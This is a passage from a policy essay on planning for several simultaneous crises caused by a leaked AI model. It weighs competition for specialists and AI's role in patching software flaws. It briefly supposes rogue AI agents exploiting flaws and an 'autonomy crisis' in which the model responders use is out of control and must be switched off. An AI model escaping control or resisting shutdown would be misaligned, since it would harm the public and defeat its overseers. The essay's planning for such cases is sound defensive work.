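The body Hersman proposes would not supply many responders, and it might even compete for them, since it would need the same few people who understand both AI and weapons. She wants it to start with biology because ways of sharing information about cyber threats already exist. That is reasonable, but if cyber warnings go to one body and biological warnings to another, neither may notice that the two sets of warnings come from the same stolen model. She does call for close coordination with the existing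 cyber centres and for crisis exercises with AI companies. At least one of those exercises should involve two crises from the same leak, and another should involve three.

### Different specialists and better defences

One objection is that the crises need different people, since a virologist can't restart a power grid. Two hurricanes in the same region require almost all the same resources, so the example of Helene and Milton probably overstates how much the responses to a blackout and a pandemic would compete.

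The objection is partly right. If competition for shared resources adds only a fifth of a unit for each pair of crises instead of a full unit, the expected loss with the driver is 0.32, only slightly above the 0.306 for independent domains. But a response can also fail for lack of a single resource. In the planning table, most of the needs don't clash, yet a shortage of AI specialists is enough to make the cyber and autonomy plan fail. Specialisation also means that idle experts in one domain can't fill gaps in another.

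A stronger objection is that AI also adds to response capacity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Anthropic reports that businesses used one of its publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The businesses were fixing their own code, which is faster than waiting for volunteers to fix someone else's. Neither criminals nor rogue AI agents can exploit a repaired flaw, so clearing the present backlog could eventually make software much safer.

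That suggests the shortage is partly one of organisation and money, which governments can address. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that Congress pay for important non-profit bodies to find and patch flaws. For now, though, AI is better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues.

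Planners should also be careful about relying on AI in every crisis. In a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack, it could take over much of the specialists' routine work. In an autonomy crisis, the model that responders rely on may be the one that is out of control, or a closely related one. They might have to switch it off when a second crisis makes it most useful, so the plan should also pass its tests without that model.
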